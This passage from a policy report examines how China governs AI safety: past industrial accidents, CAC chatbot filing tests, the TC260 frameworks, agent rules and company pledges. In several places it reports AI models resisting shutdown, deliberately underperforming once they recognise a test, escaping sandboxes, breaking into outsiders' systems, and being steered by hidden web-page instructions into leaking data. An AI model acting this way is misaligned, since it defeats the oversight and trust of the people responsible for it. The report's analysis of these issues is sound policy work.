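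GLOBE, a later study of managers, also measures uncertainty avoidance, and China scores higher than the United States on its scale for how societies actually behave. Hofstede's score seems to measure something closer to stress, while GLOBE's seems closer to a liking for rules. *The conceptual difference really matters* (Alipour, 2019) compared the two measures using company data from 44 countries. High uncertainty avoidance was associated with less corporate risk-taking on Hofstede's measure but not on GLOBE's. Writers can therefore cite a respectable index to argue either that China is bold or that it is cautious.

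Even a perfect measure of financial risk-taking would be weak evidence about technology policy. Participants in gambling experiments know the odds and bear their own losses, whereas a lab deciding whether to release a model doesn't know the odds and collects the profit, while much of the possible damage would fall on others. The lab's decision also depends on managers, investors and regulators, who may be more or less cautious than the average citizen. Weber and Ancker's *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* notes that even American and European health and safety policies show patterns of precaution too complex for a simple explanation. A national taste for gambling is even less likely to explain how China handles AI. Chinese institutions' record with dangerous technology is better evidence.

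### The Wenzhou collision

On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near the eastern city of Wenzhou. Because of a design flaw, the equipment failed to show that a train was on the track ahead, and a second high-speed train ran into the back of it on a viaduct. The collision killed 40 people and injured 172. Within about a day, workers were breaking up and burying wrecked carriages beside the line, and propaganda officials were telling newspapers not to investigate, an instruction that several ignored. Users of Weibo, a Chinese counterpart to Twitter, posted millions of messages, many of them furious.

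Within weeks of the collision, the government cut the top speed of its fastest trains from 350 to 300 kilometres per hour, ordered inspections and paused the approval of new lines. In December 2011 an official inquiry blamed flawed signal design and the railway ministry's careless approval of the signals, and held 54 officials responsible. In 2013 Beijing abolished the ministry, which had built the railways, run them and policed their safety. The high-speed network has since grown to more than 45,000 kilometres without another collision on that scale.

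Drexel and Kelley use Wenzhou as an example of concealment, which is fair for the first few days. But the accident itself is weak evidence of an unusual appetite for risk, since a high-speed derailment killed 101 people at Eschede in Germany in 1998 and another killed about 80 near Santiago de Compostela in Spain in 2013. It is more worrying today that the correction owed so much to public anger. Beijing began tightening its control of Weibo in 2013, so a similar accident would now be less likely to produce a similar outcry.

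### Coal mines

China's coal mines were for years the deadliest in the world. Official figures show 6,995 deaths in 2002 and 245 in 2022, while output roughly tripled. The rates below are deaths divided by output, with US rates from two years for comparison.

| Country and year | Deaths | Output, million tonnes | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2002 | 6,995 | about 1,420 | 4.9 |
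| China, 2022 | 245 | about 4,500 | 0.05 |
| United States, 1907 | 3,242 | about 436 | 7.4 |
| United States, 1995 | 47 | about 937 | 0.05 |

The Chinese rate fell by about 99 percent in twenty years. A comparable fall took the United States most of a century, though Chinese mines could buy machinery and copy methods that did not exist in 1907.

Chinese mine owners have hidden deaths, sometimes by paying families and journalists to keep quiet, but concealment is unlikely to explain most of the fall in the reported death rate. At the 2002 rate, mines producing 4,500 million tonnes in 2022 would have killed about 22,000 people, and owners would have had to hide nearly all of those deaths. Even if they hid nine deaths in ten, the true rate would be about 0.5 deaths per million tonnes, roughly a ninth of the 2002 figure.

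Mechanisation also lowers the number of deaths per tonne, even if each miner's job is no safer, because fewer miners dig more coal. That can't explain the whole decline either, because the number of deaths fell by more than 96 percent while the workforce shrank by much less.

The improvement came from closing thousands of small mines, merging others, replacing picks with machines, and sending inspectors who answered to Beijing. Progress was slow at first because the country needed coal and local governments needed the revenue. Some local officials owned shares in the mines they were supposed to regulate, until Beijing ordered them to sell in 2005. Progress has been uneven since. In February 2023, an open-pit mine collapsed in Inner Mongolia and killed 53 people.

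### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. He had switched off a gene in healthy embryos, at unknown risk to the children, although there were safer ways to protect them from the virus. A court later found that his team had forged an ethics approval.

The case offers some support to both sides. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article on its website celebrating the births as a breakthrough, then deleted it. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within about a day. Guidelines from 2003 already forbade such experiments but carried no serious penalty. Officials seem to have learned of this one when the public did, after an American magazine found records of the trial.

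In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then wrote clearer rules. Its new civil code, in force from January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. A criminal-law amendment in force from March 2021 allows up to seven years in prison for implanting gene-edited embryos.

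This case resembles frontier AI more closely than a train crash does, because a small team with modern tools moved faster than the rules and outsiders could not see what it was doing. The secrecy was not purely Chinese, since several American scientists knew of the plan in advance and raised no public alarm. The punishment may well deter other ambitious researchers, but it could not undo the changes to the children's genes.

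### How flying became safe

Chinese airlines had a poor safety record in the early 1990s. In 1994 an airliner broke up near Xi'an after mechanics connected two control plugs the wrong way round, and all 160 people aboard died. Over the following years the aviation regulator rewrote its rules to follow international standards, worked with American officials and Boeing on training and inspection, and restrained airlines that expanded faster than they could train pilots. After a crash in August 2010, Chinese airlines flew for more than eleven years without a fatal airliner accident, one of the best records of any large country.

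That run ended in March 2022, when a China Eastern aircraft dived into a hillside, killing 132 people. International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, but Chinese investigators published none in the three years after the crash. An industry can evidently be secretive about accidents and still be very good at preventing them.

Aviation had advantages that coal lacked. China bought most of its aircraft abroad, along with the manuals and maintenance schedules, and foreign authorities could bar unsafe airlines from landing. Chinese regulators could also learn from decades of accidents in other countries. Flying and maintenance also produce frequent minor incidents, which let a careful airline find a fault before it kills anyone. Aviation shows that Chinese organisations can run a dangerous technology very safely when they have tested rules to adopt and outsiders checking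 their compliance. No country yet has comparably mature rules for frontier AI.

### Correction after disaster

Critics say China puts growth first, conceals failures, and reforms only after enough people have died. Defenders say the same history shows that the state can fix a problem quickly once its leaders make it a priority. These descriptions are mostly compatible because they cover different stages, but critics and defenders disagree about what to expect next. The speed of past corrections matters here. Beijing cut rail speeds within weeks, introduced criminal penalties for implanting edited embryos in a little over two years, and took two decades to reform coal mining. It moved fastest where it directly controlled a few large organisations, and slowest where thousands of small producers, and the officials who profited from them, stood to lose money.

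By that reasoning, frontier AI should be one of the easier cases, because a handful of companies build the most capable Chinese models and the state knows where those companies are. But unlike a railway, which can slow its trains and recall faulty equipment, a company that has published a model's parameters cannot get back the copies people have downloaded.

A more serious problem is that correction after the event limits how many accidents happen and does nothing about the size of the first one. Total harm is roughly

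number of accidents before correction × harm from each accident

Coal mining had a great many accidents, each of which killed relatively few people, so reform saved many lives. A single accident with frontier AI, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, could do so much harm that reform afterwards would come too late, even if the state never repeated the mistake.

This weakens the defenders' case more than the critics', because the strength that defenders point to appears only after a disaster. However, frontier AI may produce small accidents before large ones, such as a model that escapes its controls and does limited damage. A state that reacts strongly to those could still prevent the worst, but only if news of them reaches people with power. China's experience with epidemics is discouraging on this point. After SARS in 2003, it built a national system through which hospitals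 could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, people were afraid to use the system, local officials held back information, and police reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues.

The critics' argument is also incomplete, because other countries tend to write safety rules after people die too. The United States created its Bureau of Mines in 1910, three years after the deadliest year in its coal industry. To show that China is an especially dangerous home for frontier AI, critics would need evidence that it is worse than other countries at acting before a disaster. A list of Chinese disasters can't show that without a comparable list from elsewhere.

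### What officials gain and lose

Much of this history makes more sense as a result of career incentives than of national character. Superiors in the Communist Party decide which local leaders are promoted, and for decades those leaders have believed that economic growth helps their chances. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) disputed this, finding no evidence that growth won people higher rank in the party's Central Committee, where connections mattered more. Even so, a mayor who believes growth will advance his career has a reason to tolerate a profitable but dangerous mine, and may be similarly tolerant of a promising AI company.

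Fear of instability, however, discourages officials from taking risks. An accident that leads angry parents to protest can end a career built on years of economic growth. Under a practice known as the one-vote veto, a serious failure on safety or public order can cancel an official's good marks for everything else. This gives officials equally strong reasons to prevent accidents and to hide them.

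Suppose an official faces a career cost *L* if an accident becomes known. His expected loss is

*p* × *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of an accident and *q* is the chance that his superiors find out about it. He can reduce *p* through inspections, which cost money and slow down growth, or he can reduce *q* by keeping people quiet. Halving either number protects his career equally well, but only the first protects anyone else. If Beijing raises the penalty without improving its own sources of information, it makes both prevention and concealment more attractive.

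Something like this happened in 2004, when the central government gave each province a ceiling for accidental deaths and made it harder for officials to win promotion if they exceeded it. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), by Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, found that deaths fell further in provinces that built safety into their assessments of local officials. The incentive therefore seems to have saved lives. But a suspicious number of provinces reported totals just below their ceilings and very few just above, which suggests that officials were also adjusting the figures.

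Officials already have a strong incentive to pursue growth in frontier AI, because cities compete for successful AI companies and the tax revenue and prestige they bring. Fear of instability makes officials alert to a chatbot that says something politically inflammatory, since anyone can take a screenshot and cause trouble the same day. It makes them less alert to a model that could help with a biological attack, because the model causes no unrest until somebody uses it. Unless Beijing makes companies test for that danger and report what they find, an official who ignores it will probably have moved to another post before it matters.

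## What does the Chinese state require, and what does it mean by safety?

The Chinese government requires companies to test their models and report the results, but the compulsory tests mostly concern what chatbots tell the public. Most of what officials have written about weapons and loss of control is in non-binding documents.

### From finished model to public chatbot

The main rules are the interim measures for generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot, also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator.

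The measures don't contain pass marks. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards, supplied them in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A developer that follows this document goes through roughly these steps:

1. Check the training data. Staff sample each source and reject it if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. They then read at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, of which 96 percent must be acceptable, and run software over at least a tenth of it, where the pass mark is 98 percent.
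2. Compile at least 10,000 keywords for filtering out forbidden material.
3. Write at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent.
4. Test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it ought to answer.
5. Send the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and passes the file to Beijing.
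6. Launch once the CAC has accepted the filing. If the provider later finds illegal output, it must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

A company that builds an app on a model another developer has already filed only has to register the app locally. By the end of March 2025, developers had completed 346 full filings.

TC260's document and the national standard that followed it in November 2025 are formally guidance. But the regulator expects a filing to contain an assessment of this kind, so a company that wants to launch can't ignore it. The CAC can also delay launches across the whole industry. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* recounts that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules, and several major products came out only after August.

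### How much of the test is political

TC260 sorts the 31 risks that a model must avoid into five groups. The table shows how many keywords the 2024 document asks for.

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum keywords for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 |
| Commercial offences, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | none |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | none |
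| Unreliability in sensitive uses, such as medical advice | 2 | none |

Three of the eight risks in the top row are plainly political: calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to social stability. Three others (terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography) would appear on most companies' lists in any country. Officials can stretch the remaining two, harmful falsehoods and anything else the law forbids, to cover politics.

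Politics therefore accounts for three to five of the 31 risks, or 10 to 16 percent, but 600 to 1,000 of the 2,500 keywords that TC260 assigns to particular risks, or 24 to 40 percent. A chatbot also cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics, because some of the questions it must answer are about China's political system, history and national heroes.

The 2024 document does mention frontier risks. TC260 told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test to this advice, and biological and chemical weapons are not among the 31 risks, so a model could pass without being asked about pathogens.

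The pass mark would be wrong for that purpose anyway. If a model answers acceptably 90 percent of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

That may be tolerable for insults, which each do little harm, but a single correct answer about how to make a virus more infectious could be disastrous.

The measures also exempt developers that do not offer their model to the public. The filing rules would therefore not yet apply to a Chinese model that broke out of its test environment before release, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

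One newer rule does cover research. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final measures on ethics review, which require universities, institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but officials dropped that phrase, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. (*AI Safety in China* is the newsletter of Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organisation. It is one of the most detailed English sources on these rules, but it is not neutral, because Concordia belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety.) Certain high-risk projects need a further round of expert review. How much protection this gives depends on risk-assessment standards that state bodies had not yet written when the measures came out.

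### Frontier risks in official texts

TC260 first described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*. The committee could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to NDTV's *Explained*, a syndicated Reuters report. The committee also warned that AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons.

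A year later, TC260 added to version 2.0 of its framework the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, the drafters attributed the revision to breakthroughs "beyond expectation". Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed a new warning that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but found the remedy unsatisfying because TC260 proposed only that developers do more to assess how security flaws spread from open models.

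Some of these fears had come true by the time TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework cites industry reports of models disabling a shutdown script so that they could keep working, deliberately doing worse once they recognised a test, and breaking into outsiders' systems to improve their scores. The last example resembles what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, though the framework names no company. It adds that AI has begun to speed up its own development by improving itself, and that people should watch whether this outpaces their ability to control it.

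TC260 also says that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and that developers cannot fix every copy after release. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders can hardly audit them.

The same framework makes innovation the "first priority" and offers companies regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try new products under supervision with some tolerance for error. It also counts foreign export controls, such as American ones, as a safety risk because they can cut off chips and software. The English translation includes them in the same list of risks as rogue AI.

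None of the three frameworks is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says version 3.0 is "not mandatory" but is a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses these annual updates to keep its influence without rushing into new binding law.

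Other official texts carry more authority, but they ask little of developers.

| Text | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan | February 2025 | Government bodies |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | The state, in general terms; no new duties for companies |
| Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC | July 2026 | Nobody in law, though officials treat it as direction |

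Tse cites the emergency plan as proof that Beijing takes AI safety seriously. Under the plan, officials are to prepare for AI incidents as they do for epidemics, which gives local leaders a reason to pay attention to a danger that has not yet caused unrest. But the plan doesn't specify what laboratories should test. In the new clause of the Cybersecurity Law, legislators promise to support AI research and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

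Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, for the first time. In his speech, he asked for close attention to AI's risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months later, TC260 used almost the same words in the principles of version 3.0. Leaders' phrases often appear later in Chinese standards and regulations, so the speech matters more than its legal status suggests. But it is also easy to copy a phrase into a document without changing what anyone does.

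### How high a priority?

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report with a method for ranking AI risks. According to AI Safety in China, the method considers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe harms that already occur ranked highest. Data leaks by industry chatbots, which are frequent but not very severe, ranked as a medium priority. CAICT rated loss of control "medium-low" because it thought this was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature, but it recommended long-term monitoring and preparation.

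This ranking puts common, moderate harms above a rare and enormous one. Safety research takes years, so a low priority now may leave officials without tools when they need them. The ranking might be reasonable if they could wait until the danger was close and then act. Including technological maturity makes the ranking worse, since it counts against preparing for anything that does not exist yet.

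The report also did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, which surprised AI Safety in China because CAICT's own president had spoken about it. In a white paper on arms control that month, the central government said that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent", but the sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention dangers from AI.

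Official attention grew in 2026. In February, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the list of risks its safety benchmark is meant to test, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack real systems outside, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. AI Safety in China reported later that month that the regulator had also drawn attention to the risks of combining AI with biology.

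Wang's list closely matches that summer's events. A month after the Hugging Face break-in, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. By CAICT's own method, incidents like these should move loss of control up the ranking, because they make it look more likely and less speculative. It is less clear whether CAICT would agree, since its low rating applied to a self-aware artificial general intelligence, which is a more extreme case than a model that escapes a sandbox to cheat on a test.

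### Two interventions

Two episodes from 2026 give a better idea of how Chinese officials behave when a new AI product worries them.

The first concerns AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, a relative or a lover. In April the CAC and four other agencies issued final rules for "anthropomorphic AI interaction services", which took effect on 15 July. The rules ban virtual partners and family members for minors, require modes suited to different ages, and require parental consent for users under 14. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or an emergency contact.

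Officials also listened to the industry. The December draft covered all humanlike AI and required a human to take over the conversation in a crisis. The final rules apply only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, with exceptions for tutors and office assistants, and no longer require a human takeover. Even so, the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that both companies would switch off features of this kind. Two of China's richest technology companies chose to withdraw a product rather than test the limits of a new rule, which is good evidence that binding rules change company conduct in China. But these rules address emotional dependence and harm to children, so the case shows little about whether the CAC could judge a dangerous frontier model.

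The other episode began with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. It spread very quickly in China early in 2026, and people there called running it "raising lobsters", after its mascot. AI Safety in China describes how officials responded:

- On 5 February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that some versions carried relatively high security risks.
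- In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plugins and of hidden instructions in web pages that could make the agent leak data.
- A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which also warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

The warnings reached ordinary people. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and users forwarded a People's Daily report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the program safely, and an industry alliance began testing the cloud services people used to run it.

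Correction usually follows a disaster, but this time officials acted publicly and within weeks, before any catastrophe. They did not stop the adoption of agents, which Beijing wants in every industry. But the dangers were familiar. Cybersecurity agencies deal with stolen data and software flaws every day, and they could see people installing the program. They would find it much harder to notice that a model inside a company had learned to hide its abilities from testers.

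OpenClaw sped up work on agents in general. TC260 published a 90-page report that lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the committee also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Forkast reports that developers must sort an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone.

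It is unclear how strictly this policy binds companies. Forkast calls it a regulation, while NDTV calls it guidelines. Officials evidently think it isn't enough, because they have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

### Has the meaning of *anquan* changed?

Because *anquan* can mean safety or security, people can read the same record in opposite ways. Contacts of Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and author, told him at WAIC in 2026 that safety in China still means control of information. The China Media Project's account of the 31 risks is consistent with this view. The Wire's *China's Landmark Framework for Agentic AI and Why It Matters* applies the argument to the new rules for agents, which it treats as an extension of existing content controls to programs that can act as well as generate content. CAICT itself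 reported in 2025 that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks the state's meaning of safety is widening. The sequence of official texts supports him. In 2024 a voluntary framework described loss of control as a hypothetical future danger. By September 2026 the head of state, the internet regulator and the main standards committee had all publicly addressed it within a three-month period. TC260 also set up an AI safety working group in March 2026. Its chairman, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, told the first meeting that the group should anticipate frontier risks.

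Much of the disagreement goes away once one recognises that the old meaning of *anquan* is still in use. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, version 3.0 of the framework covers the catastrophic risks that worry American legislators, together with ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and threats to cultural diversity. It suggests that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while Beijing fears technology escaping the order of state and society. On that view, loss of control fits easily into *anquan*, since an AI that nobody can command also threatens political order. Chinese officials could therefore become more interested in rogue AI without becoming less interested in censorship.

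So Triolo seems right about what officials now worry about, and Graylin's contacts seem right about what companies must prove before they launch a chatbot. The compulsory tests have numerical requirements and pass marks, and the regulator can refuse a filing. For frontier risks, there are principles and advice but few comparable tests that a developer can fail.

This could change quickly because the hard part, the power to examine every chatbot before release, is already in place. An American government would have to create that power, while the CAC could add questions about pathogens and sandbox escapes to a procedure that companies already follow. It would also need testers who could judge the answers and a rule that covers models before they reach the public. If the mandatory standard for agents includes tests for deception or escape, with a pass mark, the state will have made frontier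 safety a requirement. If it covers only permissions, data leaks and forbidden content, the sceptics will have a stronger case.

The State Council, China's cabinet, also lacks explicit legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of an AI system that poses an extreme risk. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that it should have this authority. He wants this to follow a comprehensive AI law, which the government announced plans for in 2023 but has not passed. Three groups of scholars have drafted versions. Two articles in state media replied in April 2026 that conditions were "not ripe" or that such a law was inadvisable, because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. A foreign ministry official has since said that research on legislation is accelerating. Beijing could surely stop a Chinese company from doing almost anything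 even without Zhou's proposal, but a clear legal trigger would help companies know what they must report and officials know when they should act.

### Talking to the Americans

The difference in meaning also affects diplomacy. The American and Chinese governments held formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, and agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Official talks then stopped for two years. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

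An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) doubts that Beijing took the earlier talks seriously. She says it used them mainly to gather information about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. She suggests checking whether technical experts attend this time.

The leaders met again in September 2026, in the United States. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

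An incident channel could be useful even if the two governments distrust each other. If a model escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, it might look like a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Officials on both sides would need to agree on what to report. Xiao Qian's proposals for narrow cooperation, which AI Safety in China summarises, include a dialogue on terminology, though this may take longer than expected because *anquan* covers so much.

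## What do Chinese laboratories themselves do about safety?

Chinese regulators examine chatbots before public release but ask few questions about frontier risks, so most of what laboratories do about those risks is voluntary. Chinese developers have made written promises, published a few tests and, since the summer of 2026, occasionally held something back.

### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones

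At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached others beforehand. British officials later added the names of more companies, including the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

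In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments drafted by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade body whose secretariat is at CAICT. The English text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax signed, as did ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, but Moonshot did not.

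| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks at every stage, including before release | Manage risks at every stage, with a specialist team and a named leader |
| Testing | Use internal tests and, as appropriate, outside ones | Have experts attack the model before each release or update; give priority to reasoning, decision-making and uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
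| Limits | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable | Set "realistic" risk baselines |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Follow a plan made in advance; in the extreme, don't develop or release the model | No specific promise |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt business data, test defences, prepare for incidents |
| Open release | No separate promise | Take "appropriate" safety measures |
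| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework for severe risks and report on progress | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities and limits |
| Research | Study the risks AI poses to society | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |

The largest difference is in what companies must do when a test goes badly. Seoul signatories have to name a level of risk they won't accept and give up any model they can't bring below it. Chinese signatories only have to set a "realistic" baseline, and each company can decide what is realistic and what to do after a bad result. The Chinese text also doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, so a company could keep every promise in it without checking whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen.

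In some ways the Chinese companies promised more. They committed to putting a named person in charge of safety, testing again at every update, and taking "appropriate" precautions before publishing a model's parameters. Chinese developers most need a rule for open release, but "appropriate" is too vague to be a strong one.

Singer suggests that thresholds looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. He also thinks the Chinese promises carry more weight than most voluntary pledges, because the industry ministry backs the alliance. Alliance working groups wrote recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the December 2024 text will become the basis for regulation, which makes its lack of thresholds more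 important.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Seoul signatories, including Zhipu, promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Zhipu had still not published one by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades nine AI companies. Zhipu has therefore broken its promise to publish, whatever it does in private.

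In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though they called compliance patchy worldwide. They added that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of Chinese commitments that July. A reader commented under the article that this was "highly misleading" because the second round was only the alliance's plan for future work, so no company had signed it. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first round.

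CAICT presented the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) at WAIC together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute. The framework belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of such institutions. The published text lists no company signatories, so we can't infer anything about DeepSeek from the company's absence.

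The July document is a set of promises in the same form as the first, with mostly identical wording, so "work plan" is a strange description. CnAISDA added promises to cooperate internationally and to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The companies had promised in December to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, but those words are missing from the July version. The text therefore became stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control, the opposite of what one would expect from the official documents of the same period.

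The company disclosures are harder to judge because, according to the reader, they are the companies' own accounts of what they had done. The link in the reply leads to CAICT's website. Self-reporting is better than silence because a company can later be caught misdescribing its practices, but it can't show that the practices work. CAICT described testing with the signatories as a next step, though it already had some test results by then. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that it published assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in the same month.

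Both sides of this exchange can be mostly right, because they are talking about different promises. Companies may well have done much of what the Chinese text requires, since it is fairly easy to satisfy, but nobody has pointed to a Chinese company that has done what the Seoul commitments require.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments | Framework published by June 2026 | Answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey |
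|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed at the summit | Signed | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | Signed | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | Signed | No | No |
| MiniMax | Joined later | Signed | Not covered | Not covered |
| ByteDance | No | Signed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Moonshot | No | No | Not covered | Not covered |

### Zhipu delays a model

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the model's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had ever before publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

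In the meantime, Zhipu offered the model in tiers. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, only vetted security partners could use the most sensitive functions for exploiting flaws, and the company added safeguards so that the model would refuse malicious requests but still help people test their own defences. Zhipu also started a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

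A delay like this helps if maintainers use it to repair flaws before attackers get the same tool for finding them. But two weeks is short, because the ledger lists an average of nine vulnerabilities per project, volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and users aren't protected until they install the repairs.

Zhipu's access programme gave its partners a useful head start, but it delayed access for others only briefly, because anyone can use the model once its parameters are public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. The American companies can do this because they keep the parameters private.

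Zhipu may have had other reasons to wait. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that, a little over a month before the GLM-5.3 announcement, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, so Zhipu might have wanted to look responsible. Calling a model too dangerous to release immediately is also good advertising, as it was earlier for American developers. However, leaders of Chinese laboratories said at WAIC that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and two weeks would be an odd length for a delay if Zhipu had been ordered to restrict access.

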